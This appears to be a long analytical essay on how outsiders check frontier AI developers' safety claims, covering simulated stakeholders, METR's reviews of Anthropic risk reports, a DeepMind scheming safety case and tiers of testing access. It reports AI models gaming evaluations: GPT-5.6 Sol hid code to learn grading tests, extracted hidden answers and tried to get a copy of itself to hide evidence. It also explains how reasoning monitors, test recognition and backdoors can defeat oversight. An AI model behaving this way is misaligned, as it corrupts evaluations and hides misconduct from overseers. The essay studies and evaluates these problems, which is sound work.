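Consulting real people takes time, and a developer has to tell outsiders about a product it may want to keep secret. A simulated stakeholder answers within seconds and costs very little. *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) reviewed sixteen proposals for replacing human participants in research or product development with AI, including three commercial products. Fourteen mentioned speed or scale, eight mentioned cost and eight mentioned demographic diversity. Six argued that simulation would protect people from harmful experiments. One estimated that a language model was about thirty times cheaper than workers on a standard online platform.

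The need for secrecy is another reason to simulate affected people before a release, but it does not always rule out real people. Clinicians tried ChatGPT for Clinicians before launch, and OpenAI has given biology experts versions of its models without safeguards. Confidentiality agreements may work for a few hundred testers but would offer less protection in a survey of thousands.

Simulating affected people can serve two purposes, which need very different evidence. The first is to suggest objections worth checking. If a simulated parent warns that a new tutoring model will simply do the child's homework, the company can test for that, whoever thought of it, and will lose little time if the warning is wrong.

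The other purpose is to find out what a group thinks. If the company runs the same prompt a hundred times and reports that 80% of parents are comfortable with the tutor, it is making a claim about real parents. That claim is worthless unless the simulated answers match those real parents would have given.

Fulay and Roy (2025), in *The Empty Chair*, tested a tool that transcribed a discussion as it happened and generated simulated comments from relevant groups that were not in the room. A 19-person student assembly used it while discussing how to make a campus more sustainable. Participants and facilitators found that it started new discussions and raised valuable points they had not considered. They also found some comments too general, and worried that people would rely too much on AI to understand others' perspectives.

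This was a small trial, and real people were there to discard the weaker suggestions, which a developer working alone might not recognise. The developer would also have no way of knowing what the simulation had missed, so a short list of objections from a simulated parent is not evidence that real parents have few.

*Beyond the Townhall* (2026), a study of public consultation on city planning, accepts that a simulated audience can suggest questions people might ask, such as how much a project will cost. It objects to firms that sell "synthetic audiences" to predict public reactions, because nobody has shown that these audiences reproduce the full range of real people's preferences. The study used AI to talk with people rather than imitate them. The conversations were optional, but participants averaged about five turns with one AI agent and eight with another, and their questions stayed close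 to the project. An AI developer could use the same approach to consult more people at lower cost. But the participants were paid online workers discussing a fictional city, so they had nothing at stake.

Two other papers give reasons to doubt that simulations can replace a public. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) built simulated participants from the age, sex, province, occupation, party and initial opinion of people in a real public deliberation. It concludes that its results weigh against using such participants in place of a public in policy decisions. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues that a simulated democracy is a different kind of thing from a real one, partly because simulated opinions tend to drift towards a model's default views during discussion. It also points out that people may prefer a consensus statement written by AI to one written by a human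 mediator, even if they understand each other no better.

### Objections that would remain if simulations were accurate

Agnew and colleagues separate problems that better technology might solve from problems it could not. Language models invent facts, keep the attitudes of the period when they were trained, and represent some groups poorly, all of which could improve. But even if a simulation could predict exactly what every parent would say about the tutoring model, Agnew and colleagues would still object to using it in the parents' place.

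Consent is one reason to consult real people rather than simulate them. People in a real review can withhold information or refuse to take part, and a refusal may be a protest against the product. A simulation will answer even if the people it represents would have refused. Birhane and colleagues maintain that participation requires people to know they are participating, and the real parents represented by the simulated parent would not know.

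Agnew and colleagues draw on political theory to argue that a representative has to act in people's interests and respond to them. Even an accurate simulation of parents is therefore not a reason to stop consulting the parents themselves. Parents who change their minds, or who think the simulation has misunderstood them, need some way to correct it, and the proposals that Agnew and colleagues reviewed offered none.

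Real reviewers can also help hold a developer accountable. A parent who sees something alarming in a review can complain to a regulator or a newspaper, whereas a simulated parent can do so only if the developer has set it up that way. The developer also writes the simulated parent's prompt and can rerun the simulation if it dislikes the answer.

Agnew and colleagues raise another objection, specific to research. Researchers interpret a person's answer partly by imagining themselves in that person's place. If an alien clicked on a rating scale, a researcher could not safely record a preference, because nobody would know what the click meant. The same doubt applies to language models, though less strongly, because they learn from human writing. A perfectly accurate simulation would make this less of a problem for predicting what people will say, but it would still be a poor basis for understanding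 why they say it.

Later papers have mostly agreed that simulation should not replace people. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) argues that language models can complement but not replace human participants. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) revisits the objections of Agnew and colleagues, including the concern that text resembling a survey response does not come from any living person's experience.

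Simulation is easier to defend if the company was never going to consult parents, because a simulated parent then takes no one's place and might catch a real problem. Some of the objections also apply to real consultations. The participants in OpenAI's survey did not control the outcome either, although they could decline to take part or criticise the process in public. But a cheap simulation could make it easier for a company to decide that it need not ask any real people, especially if it can then announce that it has "consulted parents".

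Protecting people from harm is a better reason for simulation than saving money. Asking someone who is suicidal to test an unreleased chatbot could be dangerous, and Agnew and colleagues accept that simulation's technical shortcomings do not refute this argument. But a developer could instead consult clinicians, as OpenAI did, or people who have recovered from a crisis and are willing to help.

*'Simulacrum of Stories'* (2024) recommends that researchers who still want to use simulated participants disclose it, choose the model carefully and validate the results. It advises caution about conclusions on a minority group unless there is strong evidence that the training data include material from the group's members, not just about them. Validation may require members of the group to read invented accounts of lives like theirs, which can take a lot of time and be distressing if the accounts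 are false or trivial. Agnew and colleagues would go further and let the people concerned help set the agenda and then monitor their simulated substitutes, so a developer would still have to recruit them.

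## What outsiders can establish from a developer's documents

An outsider can check much of the case for releasing a model by reading the developer's documents, without using the model. Reading takes fewer resources than testing, and it lets a reviewer check whether the developer's conclusion follows from its evidence, which testing can't show. But nearly all of that evidence comes from the developer, so a reviewer can establish far more if the developer shares unpublished material and answers questions about it.

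### How a document review works

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) is a good example of outsiders reviewing a developer's documents. It covers Anthropic's February 11, 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, a model the company had recently released.

The reviewer first identifies the main claim. Anthropic claimed that the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It used "sabotage" to mean a model acting on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It supported this conclusion with four general claims about the model and an assessment of eight ways sabotage might happen, such as a model deliberately doing poor work on safety research. METR rated each of these separately because the main claim could depend heavily on a single weak step.

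Next, the reviewer traces each claim to its evidence. Anthropic had judged the model's ability to do research mainly from a survey in which none of 16 employees thought it could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR found in the model's system card that three of the 16 had originally called this likely and two had thought it already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up, and METR worried that they might have felt pressure to do so. Anyone could have found this, since the system card was already public.

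The remaining material was private. METR read the five redacted passages and asked Anthropic for clarification or more information on more than two dozen points. The answers led METR to drop three of its objections. In another answer, Anthropic disclosed that its experiments with SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can complete a hidden task unnoticed, had methodological problems, and that Opus 4.6 probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's skill at hiding things, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

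The reviewer then judges the redactions. METR considers what kind of text is missing, whether the stated reason for removing it is accurate, whether secrecy is worth the loss to the public, and whether the missing text affects any of METR's disagreements with the developer. It largely approved of the five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report. But it noted that one passage Anthropic had withheld as intellectual property was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property, and that Anthropic could have published part of another with little harm.

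Redactions matter because a public version can mislead without containing anything false. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version expressed less certainty. Its central estimate was just below two, and although Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, it also called a figure above two plausible. A reviewer who has seen both versions can warn readers about such a gap but may not be free to explain it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

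Finally, the reviewer gives a verdict. METR reports separately on whether the developer has presented its evidence clearly, whether the reasoning is sound, and whether METR agrees with the claim. It can therefore accept a conclusion while finding the argument for it weak, as it did more than once in 2026. It also grades each objection as minor, significant or critical, where critical means severe enough to affect the report's main conclusion.

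### The 2025 pilot

METR had more ways to check Anthropic's statements in the pilot than in any of the later reviews described here. The pilot report argued that sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 was very low, mainly because the model was unreliable at complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and probably had no dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next.

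According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft of its own internal review, sample data from its alignment tests, and internal evidence about the model's ability to work unsupervised. METR also had permission to ask Apollo Research what it had observed when testing an early checkpoint.

METR then gave Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions to confirm or deny. One was that METR knew of every special tool or setting that made the model more capable. Another was that Anthropic had not penalised the model for writing down reasoning about deception or cheating. To check Anthropic's answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen those answers. It managed to interview only one, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is a weak check, although the possibility of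 more might discourage a company from giving false answers.

The item about penalties led to the most important discovery. Anthropic's monitoring relied partly on reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. If training punishes a model for writing about cheating, the model may keep cheating without writing about it, and a monitor that reads the reasoning will miss the problem. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Careful reading would not have exposed this, because the company was mistaken about its own training.

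METR agreed that the risk was low but thought Anthropic had overstated some of its evidence. Even if Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning during a complex task, recognising a test or leaving a bad motive unmentioned might be simple enough to do without written reasoning. METR also questioned an experiment in which auditors found flaws that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. Those flaws were common and easy to trigger, so finding them showed little about whether the auditors would notice subtle ones.

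An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and the final version listed nine minor and three significant ones. The difference is only a rough measure of what Anthropic fixed, because some of the final issues were new. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic also told readers more about what it had redacted. The public report mentioned that METR had seen an estimate of the increase in effective compute from an earlier model to Opus 4. METR could not verify the estimate.

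### An internal team in the outsider's role

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team reviewed the same pilot report, so the exercise allows a rare comparison between outside reviewers and colleagues acting in that role. Both groups worked from similar material, including all the redacted text, and Anthropic asked both whether the redactions were appropriate.

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) report in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that both groups endorsed the company's assessment of the risk, doubted some of its arguments and evidence, and suggested improvements for later reports. Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with the criticisms. They say that drafting the report and working with both groups led them to substantially revise their account of how sabotage might happen, and led to changes in training meant to make models' written reasoning more faithful and easier to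 monitor.

The internal team shares credit with another group, so it is hard to say how much it achieved alone. The discovery about training pressure is easier to attribute because it followed from METR's checklist and follow-up questions. It also shows that a company's employees may not know how the company trained its model, since employees had supplied the mistaken answer.

The agreement between the two groups is weaker evidence because METR received a draft of the internal review soon after starting work, so it did not form its opinion independently. Still, the pilot suggests that colleagues can act as critical outsiders well enough to find weak arguments. They can also draw on years of knowledge about the company's systems, whereas METR had to request much of its information.

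### The reviews of 2026

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from sabotage by Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. Its main objection was that Anthropic's alignment tests might not be sensitive enough. Many of them used artificial scenarios, which METR expected the model could recognise as tests. Anthropic had not examined in depth how often it did so or how this affected the results.

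METR also knew of bad behaviour that the tests had not caught. While measuring the models' capabilities, it found 19 attempts in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for the previous model, Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because METR used different methods to detect cheating in each model. None of this behaviour was severe, but it made METR suspect that Opus 4.6 misbehaved in other ways nobody had found. METR said it was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the tests.

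The second major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of the limits of the model's abilities. A survey of 16 employees would not reliably catch a dangerous new skill, and Anthropic had made few specific, testable predictions about long tasks.

METR acknowledged that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A document review before release would lack that evidence, which is a serious limitation.

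METR sent Anthropic a draft on February 25, and Anthropic returned a revised report on March 3. The revisions let METR remove two significant issues and six minor ones. One significant issue concerned how a model might acquire bad goals. Anthropic had focused on reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, but METR thought the problem could also arise at other stages. After the revision, METR moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on the claim that Anthropic's training was unlikely to produce dangerous goals.

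Both major objections remained. Six days was enough time to clarify an argument, but probably not to study whether the model recognised tests, a study METR still recommended. METR (2026) advises people to read its review of the February 11 version, which shows its opinion of the report as first received.

The next review covered the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. The concern is that a model able to do scientists' work could speed up dangerous research, including research on AI itself. Relying mainly on the same staff survey, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research and that the risk was therefore very low.

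This time METR saw the survey questions, along with an internal review, summaries of Anthropic's conversations with the five employees, and some results from the company's monitoring of its own research speed. It could also draw on the redacted passages and private answers from the earlier review. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identifies several further problems with the survey:

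- The lowest estimate that employees could choose for the model replacing an entry-level researcher was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had put the chance at 40%, the result would have looked the same as if all 16 had put it at zero.
- The survey told employees that Anthropic would use their answers to help decide whether the model had reached a safety threshold, and one heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see". Both might have encouraged low estimates.
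- One of the five employees who had originally answered differently never directly said that the model fell short of the threshold. Anthropic nevertheless reported that none of the participants believed the model met it.

The summaries eased METR's earlier worry about the five employees, since nothing in them suggested strong pressure. But METR also found a gap in the argument. Ruling out full automation was not enough, because progress could still become dangerously fast if a model carried out all the experiments while people only chose the direction of the research.

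In its original review, METR (2026) said that the developer's report on Opus 4.6 did not adequately support the conclusion that the risk was very low. METR would probably have disagreed with that conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests of the model, and months of public use, had produced no sign that Opus 4.6 could automate research in any important field.

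METR also wrote an updated review based on the changes it expected Anthropic to make, mainly a corrected account of the missing answer. Those changes removed one significant issue and one minor one. Anthropic could correct the count by editing a sentence, but fixing the answer options would require a new survey. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance", surveying more people and using neutral wording.

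The October review was much narrower. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August 2026 report, and they call their review "relatively lightweight". They made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic, none of which affected their conclusions. Anthropic redacted nothing.

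The section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) that outside reviewers examined contained eight main claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe, widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from very low in February to low. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) summarises the review as questioning the company's methods but affirming that the risk was low.

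That agreement should carry less weight than METR's agreement in March. Reviewers who see only a single document can check whether its reasoning holds together, but they have to take its facts largely on trust. The review also came too late to change that edition. Anthropic did acknowledge as a limitation of the report that models might recognise tests more often than it believed, which was the weakness METR had stressed in its review of Opus 4.6.

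### Reviewers with only public documents

Most people who want to check a developer's claims can't read its unpublished documents or question its staff. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala et al., 2026) shows how much they can still do. Google DeepMind had published a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It argued that the company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims its developer did not intend.

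Six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. Each first read the case alone and noted any concerns. The team then listed ways the model might cause harm, checked each step of the argument for reasons to doubt it, and wrote out the three best counterarguments.

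DeepMind had reasoned that to cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need to hide its actions as well as the most skilled humans can and have a basic understanding of its own situation. DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities. Part of the argument was that ordinary workplace oversight already prevents all but the most skilled people from causing severe harm.

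Barrett and colleagues answered by citing two accidents in which nobody was hiding anything. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after it installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes.

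The CrowdStrike example is stronger than the Knight Capital one, because Knight Capital's loss falls below $1 billion, which the reviewers had set as one threshold for severe harm. Neither accident shows that a model would succeed if it tried to cause such damage. But the CrowdStrike accident casts doubt on the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth, and the reviewers needed only public records to make this argument.

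The outside reviewers had trouble working out what DeepMind's safety case covered. DeepMind did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to supply their own definition. They could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use by DeepMind's own staff or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, a difference that would greatly change the stakes. They also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to release Gemini or had written it only as research.

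When DeepMind had published no analysis of a hazard, the reviewers did not know whether it had done one privately. METR could often resolve such doubts by asking. Barrett and colleagues nevertheless praise DeepMind for publishing a clear argument and making its tests available, because they could not have done the review without these.

Public documents can also show whether a developer describes its own results fairly. The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research organisation, compared the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depended on Anthropic's internal testing software or proprietary methods, and others on large computing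 budgets or settings unavailable to customers.

A result that outsiders cannot reproduce may still be correct, so Simula's more serious criticism is that Anthropic reported declines in Mythos 5's safety quietly beneath a reassuring headline. The card includes a finding by the UK AI Security Institute that the model was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, meaning that it worked against attempts to test it. The model had also become worse at resisting malicious instructions hidden in its input and at handling conversations about self-harm. Outsiders could compare the headline with these results because Anthropic published them, and they would find it harder to detect the same problem if a developer were less candid.

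Simula found similar limitations in the other companies' cards and comparable declines in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5. Anthropic disclosed more than its competitors about how its models compared with others and about contamination, which occurs when a model has seen test questions during training. But it had stopped disclosing some details about contamination.

### Making documents easier to check

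A reporting standard sets out what a developer should disclose, so that readers do not have to guess or ask the company. Researchers proposed one such standard, STREAM, in 2025 for reporting test results in documents such as system cards, beginning with tests of chemical and biological risks. Among other things, it asks developers to explain how a test relates to a real threat, how they scored it, and how hard they tried to bring out the model's full ability. It also asks them to report how well people do on the same test, because readers can learn little from a score of 70% without knowing whether experts score 40% or 95%.

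Barrett and colleagues similarly recommend that developers state in a safety case what decision it supports, describe the system and its users, and explain how long the conclusion will remain valid. The last point matters because developers keep trying to make models more capable, and a case that depends on a model being unable to do something may not hold for the next version.

The reviews above suggest several things that a standard could require.

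| What the developer would report | What a reader could then check | Example of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| A definition of the harm in question | Whether the evidence covers harm of that size | DeepMind's undefined "severe harm", noted by Barrett and colleagues |
| The full wording of a survey, its answer options and any follow-up | Whether the answers support the conclusion drawn from them | The survey of 16 Anthropic employees, criticised by METR |
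| The settings, software and computing budget for each test | Whether another laboratory gets a similar score | Benchmark results for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, examined by Simula |
| A result that would prove the claim wrong | Whether later evidence contradicts it | Limits on what Opus 4.6 could do, which METR found too vague to test |

Full disclosure is not always sensible. Publishing every question in a test of biological knowledge could help someone with bad intentions, and later models might learn the answers in training. A developer could publish a few harmless examples and let a trusted reviewer confirm that the rest are similar. For tests that are expensive to run, it could also release the model's individual answers and scores, so that readers could at least check the marking.

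A reporting standard also can't ensure that the information is true. METR's assurance checklist was in effect a private reporting standard, and Anthropic's first answer about training pressure was wrong. The company corrected it only because someone could ask for details.

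## What outsiders can establish by testing the model

Testing gives outsiders evidence that does not depend on the developer's account. Testers can give an unreleased model tasks and may find abilities or faults that the developer did not know about. How much they can conclude depends on the access and time the developer allows, whether the tasks are hard enough, and whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

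### What each level of access reveals

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three access levels (ALs). Each combines access to the model, information about it, and time to use both. The access levels describe what a tester receives, whereas the AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues describe how much confidence an audit supports.

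| Level | What testers can do with the model | What the developer tells them | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Send inputs and read outputs, including written reasoning; try several checkpoints and a safeguards-off version; switch filters on and off | Topics covered in training, the model's standing instructions and tools, how its safeguards work, and brief statements about internal test results | At least 20 business days |
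| AL2 (grey-box) | Also train the model further on their own data, see the probabilities behind its words, and see how the filters respond | Also how the company ran its tests and configured the product | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 (white-box) | Also inspect and alter the model's internal activity, and examine the filters directly | Also a detailed breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days |

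AL1 is enough to find many dangerous abilities and some ways around the safeguards. If a model refuses to explain a laboratory procedure, a tester can ask the safeguards-off version the same question to see whether the model is unable to answer or the safeguards blocked the answer. The model's written reasoning may also show that it did badly on purpose.

Testers cannot try every possible input, so their results depend heavily on how well they choose prompts. Backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger, are especially hard to find by testing. A tester who does not know the trigger could send a million ordinary prompts without setting it off.

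A version of a model with its safeguards off, meant to show the most the model can do, may also understate its abilities. Anthropic suspects that the version its biology and chemistry experts used for Mythos 5.1 had somewhat worse scientific weaknesses than the ordinary model. It still considered the results relevant, but the suspected difference modestly reduced its confidence.

AL2 access makes rare behaviour easier to measure. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next word or part of a word. If a model would give a specific dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, a tester with AL1 access might send the prompt thousands of times without seeing it. A tester who can read the probabilities can calculate roughly how likely that answer is. Training the model on a few well-chosen examples can also bring out abilities that prompting did not reveal.

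With AL3 access, testers can look for signs of deception or deliberate underperformance in the model's internal activity, even if its answers seem innocent. They can also alter that activity and see what changes. Researchers have used these methods to find behaviour that black-box tests miss, but in models whose weights anyone can download. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried them on a closed model, so their case for AL3 access at the leading companies was partly extrapolated from open models.

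Deeper access exposes more secrets. Word probabilities, for instance, can help someone work out a model's size and design. Charnock and colleagues nevertheless think leading developers could offer AL2 now, because testers can use most of these methods through an API while the weights stay on the company's servers. They add that one kind of access can't always make up for another. For example, a tester with a full description of the training data but only black-box access would still have great trouble finding a backdoor.

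Under this scheme, outsiders in 2026 mostly worked at or below AL1. For its test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had the final checkpoint, a version with safeguards turned off, the model's unedited reasoning, and updated answers to a risk questionnaire. METR could also read Mythos 5.1's reasoning, but it had only half the minimum time for AL1.

### How long testers get

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Testers have often had much less.

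| Model | Tester | Time with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
| GPT-5 | METR | Three weeks |
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks | Eight days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | METR | Ten business days |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | METR | Ten business days |

According to Charnock and colleagues, testers with three weeks or less can usually run existing tests and find obvious problems. They seldom have time to design new tests, build the software a model needs to show its full ability, or repeat a test that went wrong. The lack of time matters most when a model has an ability earlier models lacked, because testers may have no suitable test ready.

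Good information can make a short test more useful. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that AI software that read GPT-5's reasoning caught many cases of cheating and helped METR determine that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's answers to an assurance checklist, like the one METR used in Anthropic's sabotage pilot, made METR more confident that its results were not misleading.

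Outside reviewers also benefit from preparing tasks they can reuse. METR used some of the same tasks for Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, so it didn't have to start afresh each time and could compare the models. The drawback is that developers may train their models on similar tasks, whether or not they mean to game the test.

A longer test may delay the release, and the developer may keep changing the model while the testers work on an earlier version.

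### A result that depended on cheating

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. To calculate it, METR records how long skilled people take on a set of software tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve to show how the model's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts that the model will succeed half the time. A ten-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a skilled person ten hours, however quickly the model finishes them.

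METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. That estimate is imprecise but usable. The test of GPT-5.6 Sol went much worse because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic software for running agents.

METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a method the task did not allow. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests METR would use to mark its final submission. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

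| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can reliably measure |

Each way of scoring attempts in which the model cheated has a serious flaw. Counting them as failures could understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to do the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives it credit for work it did not do. Excluding them left METR without data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

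METR did not consider any of the three figures from its own test a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol would not fully automate AI research, but it had to rely on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress, which together suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

The test showed that Sol would cheat, though METR found it somewhat reassuring how openly it did so. OpenAI had also told METR about incidents inside the company, including the model's attempts to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR reasoned that if OpenAI could detect and report these faults, it would probably also detect something worse, such as a model systematically seeking power.

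That is a reasonable inference about Sol, but it makes future results hard to interpret. METR added that it might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. METR considered it impossible for a traditional pre-release test to distinguish a model that behaves better from one that hides its misbehavior better, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

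### Tests that models outgrow

To show that a model can't do something, a tester needs tasks that the model fails. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5 in June, it chose 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit to the model's abilities. Mythos 5 generally did better than an early checkpoint of its predecessor, Mythos Preview, and solved some tasks that no public model evaluated by METR had solved.

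METR could not set an upper limit, but it did see weaknesses. Mythos 5 sometimes misread subtle instructions, and in an open-ended research task it made poor choices about what to measure and which information mattered. From these observations, the general trend and a little information from Anthropic, METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR said a more confident judgment would need more time, more tests and more information from the company.

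Anthropic has had the same difficulty. Recent models have beaten the highest human scores on many of its automated tests of AI research, so it did not run those tests on Mythos 5.1. It relied more on what its staff saw when they used the model in their own work. An outsider who tests a model for two weeks does not have comparable experience with it.

This helps to explain why METR judged Mythos 5.1 mainly on company information, including the 212 benchmark scores, and used its own tests as a supplement. METR (2026) ran three:

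- Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, based on a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Mythos 5.1 did markedly better than Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5.
- Sunlight, in which the model carries out open-ended research and writes a report. Its work was below expert level.
- Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, which tests reasoning about abstract arguments. It was again below expert level.

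Mythos 5.1 was strongest on tasks where it could try something, get a clear score and try again, and weaker where it had to exercise judgment. This pattern was more informative than any single score. METR suspects that much real AI research requires judgment, because experiments are expensive and a researcher has to predict which ones are worth running. An Anthropic researcher whom METR interviewed had a similar impression of the model.

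METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had optimised its models' training for tasks like the speedrun, in which case the model's impressive score would be weaker evidence of its ability to do research in general. METR also relied on a source it could not disclose for some of its confidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities, so readers can't check an important part of the reasoning. Three tests might expose a large error in Anthropic's benchmark scores, but would probably miss a small one.

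In its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five tasks and asked whether using the model would now dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. Testing the model provides some evidence on the first question but can't answer the second, which is about the company's recent history.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence from METR's tests of public models. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Any new set of tasks will be useful only until models can do most of them, which may not take long at the current pace.

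### What internal evidence added

METR's work on Claude Mythos 5.2 allows a rare comparison between an outside test and an inside investigation. METR (2026) recorded its outside view on September 23, using API access and some information from Anthropic. On November 5, it published an assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, drawing on much more internal evidence. That assessment refers to the same snapshot of Mythos 5.2 as "Model 3 Early".

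| | Outside view, September 23 | Internal assessment, November 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What can this model contribute to AI research? | How much faster is Anthropic improving its models, and why? |
| Main evidence | METR's own tests, a questionnaire and an interview | Scores for unreleased models, data on training compute, staffing and AI use, and about 15 interviews |
| Main conclusion | A substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but unlikely to fully automate AI research | Progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025 |

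The internal assessment did not overturn the earlier view, because a company can double its pace with models that still need people to direct them. But the added access let METR answer questions that it could not have answered by prompting alone.

The first question was whether progress had sped up permanently or jumped once. In its September 1 system card, Anthropic argued that Mythos Preview had been a one-time leap, after which progress returned to its earlier rate from a higher starting point. Its evidence was the Anthropic ECI, which combines many benchmark results into one score for each model. METR could add models that Anthropic had never released and see when most employees had first been able to use them. Brinsa explains that these newer models made a lasting change in the trend look more plausible than a single jump.

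Adding the recent internal models changed the interpretation of the estimate more than the estimate itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the estimate rose from about 1.7 times the old rate, a figure from an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9. But he argues that the internal models ruled out a single jump as the explanation, which the public models alone had not done.

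METR could also investigate why progress had sped up. After seeing the data on training compute, it confidently ruled out faster growth in Anthropic's use of computing power as the explanation. It subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the figure.

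Interviews and staff polls helped METR distinguish individual productivity from the company's progress. Brinsa reports that in informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence. An employee may set up an experiment in an hour instead of a day but still have to wait for the result, or find that the idea was no good.

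Anthropic's policy sets a safety threshold for models that could replace its researchers or dramatically accelerate AI progress. On September 1 the company said that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed it, partly because Anthropic saw no sustained doubling in its pace that it could attribute to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August edition and draws on the same private data, agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

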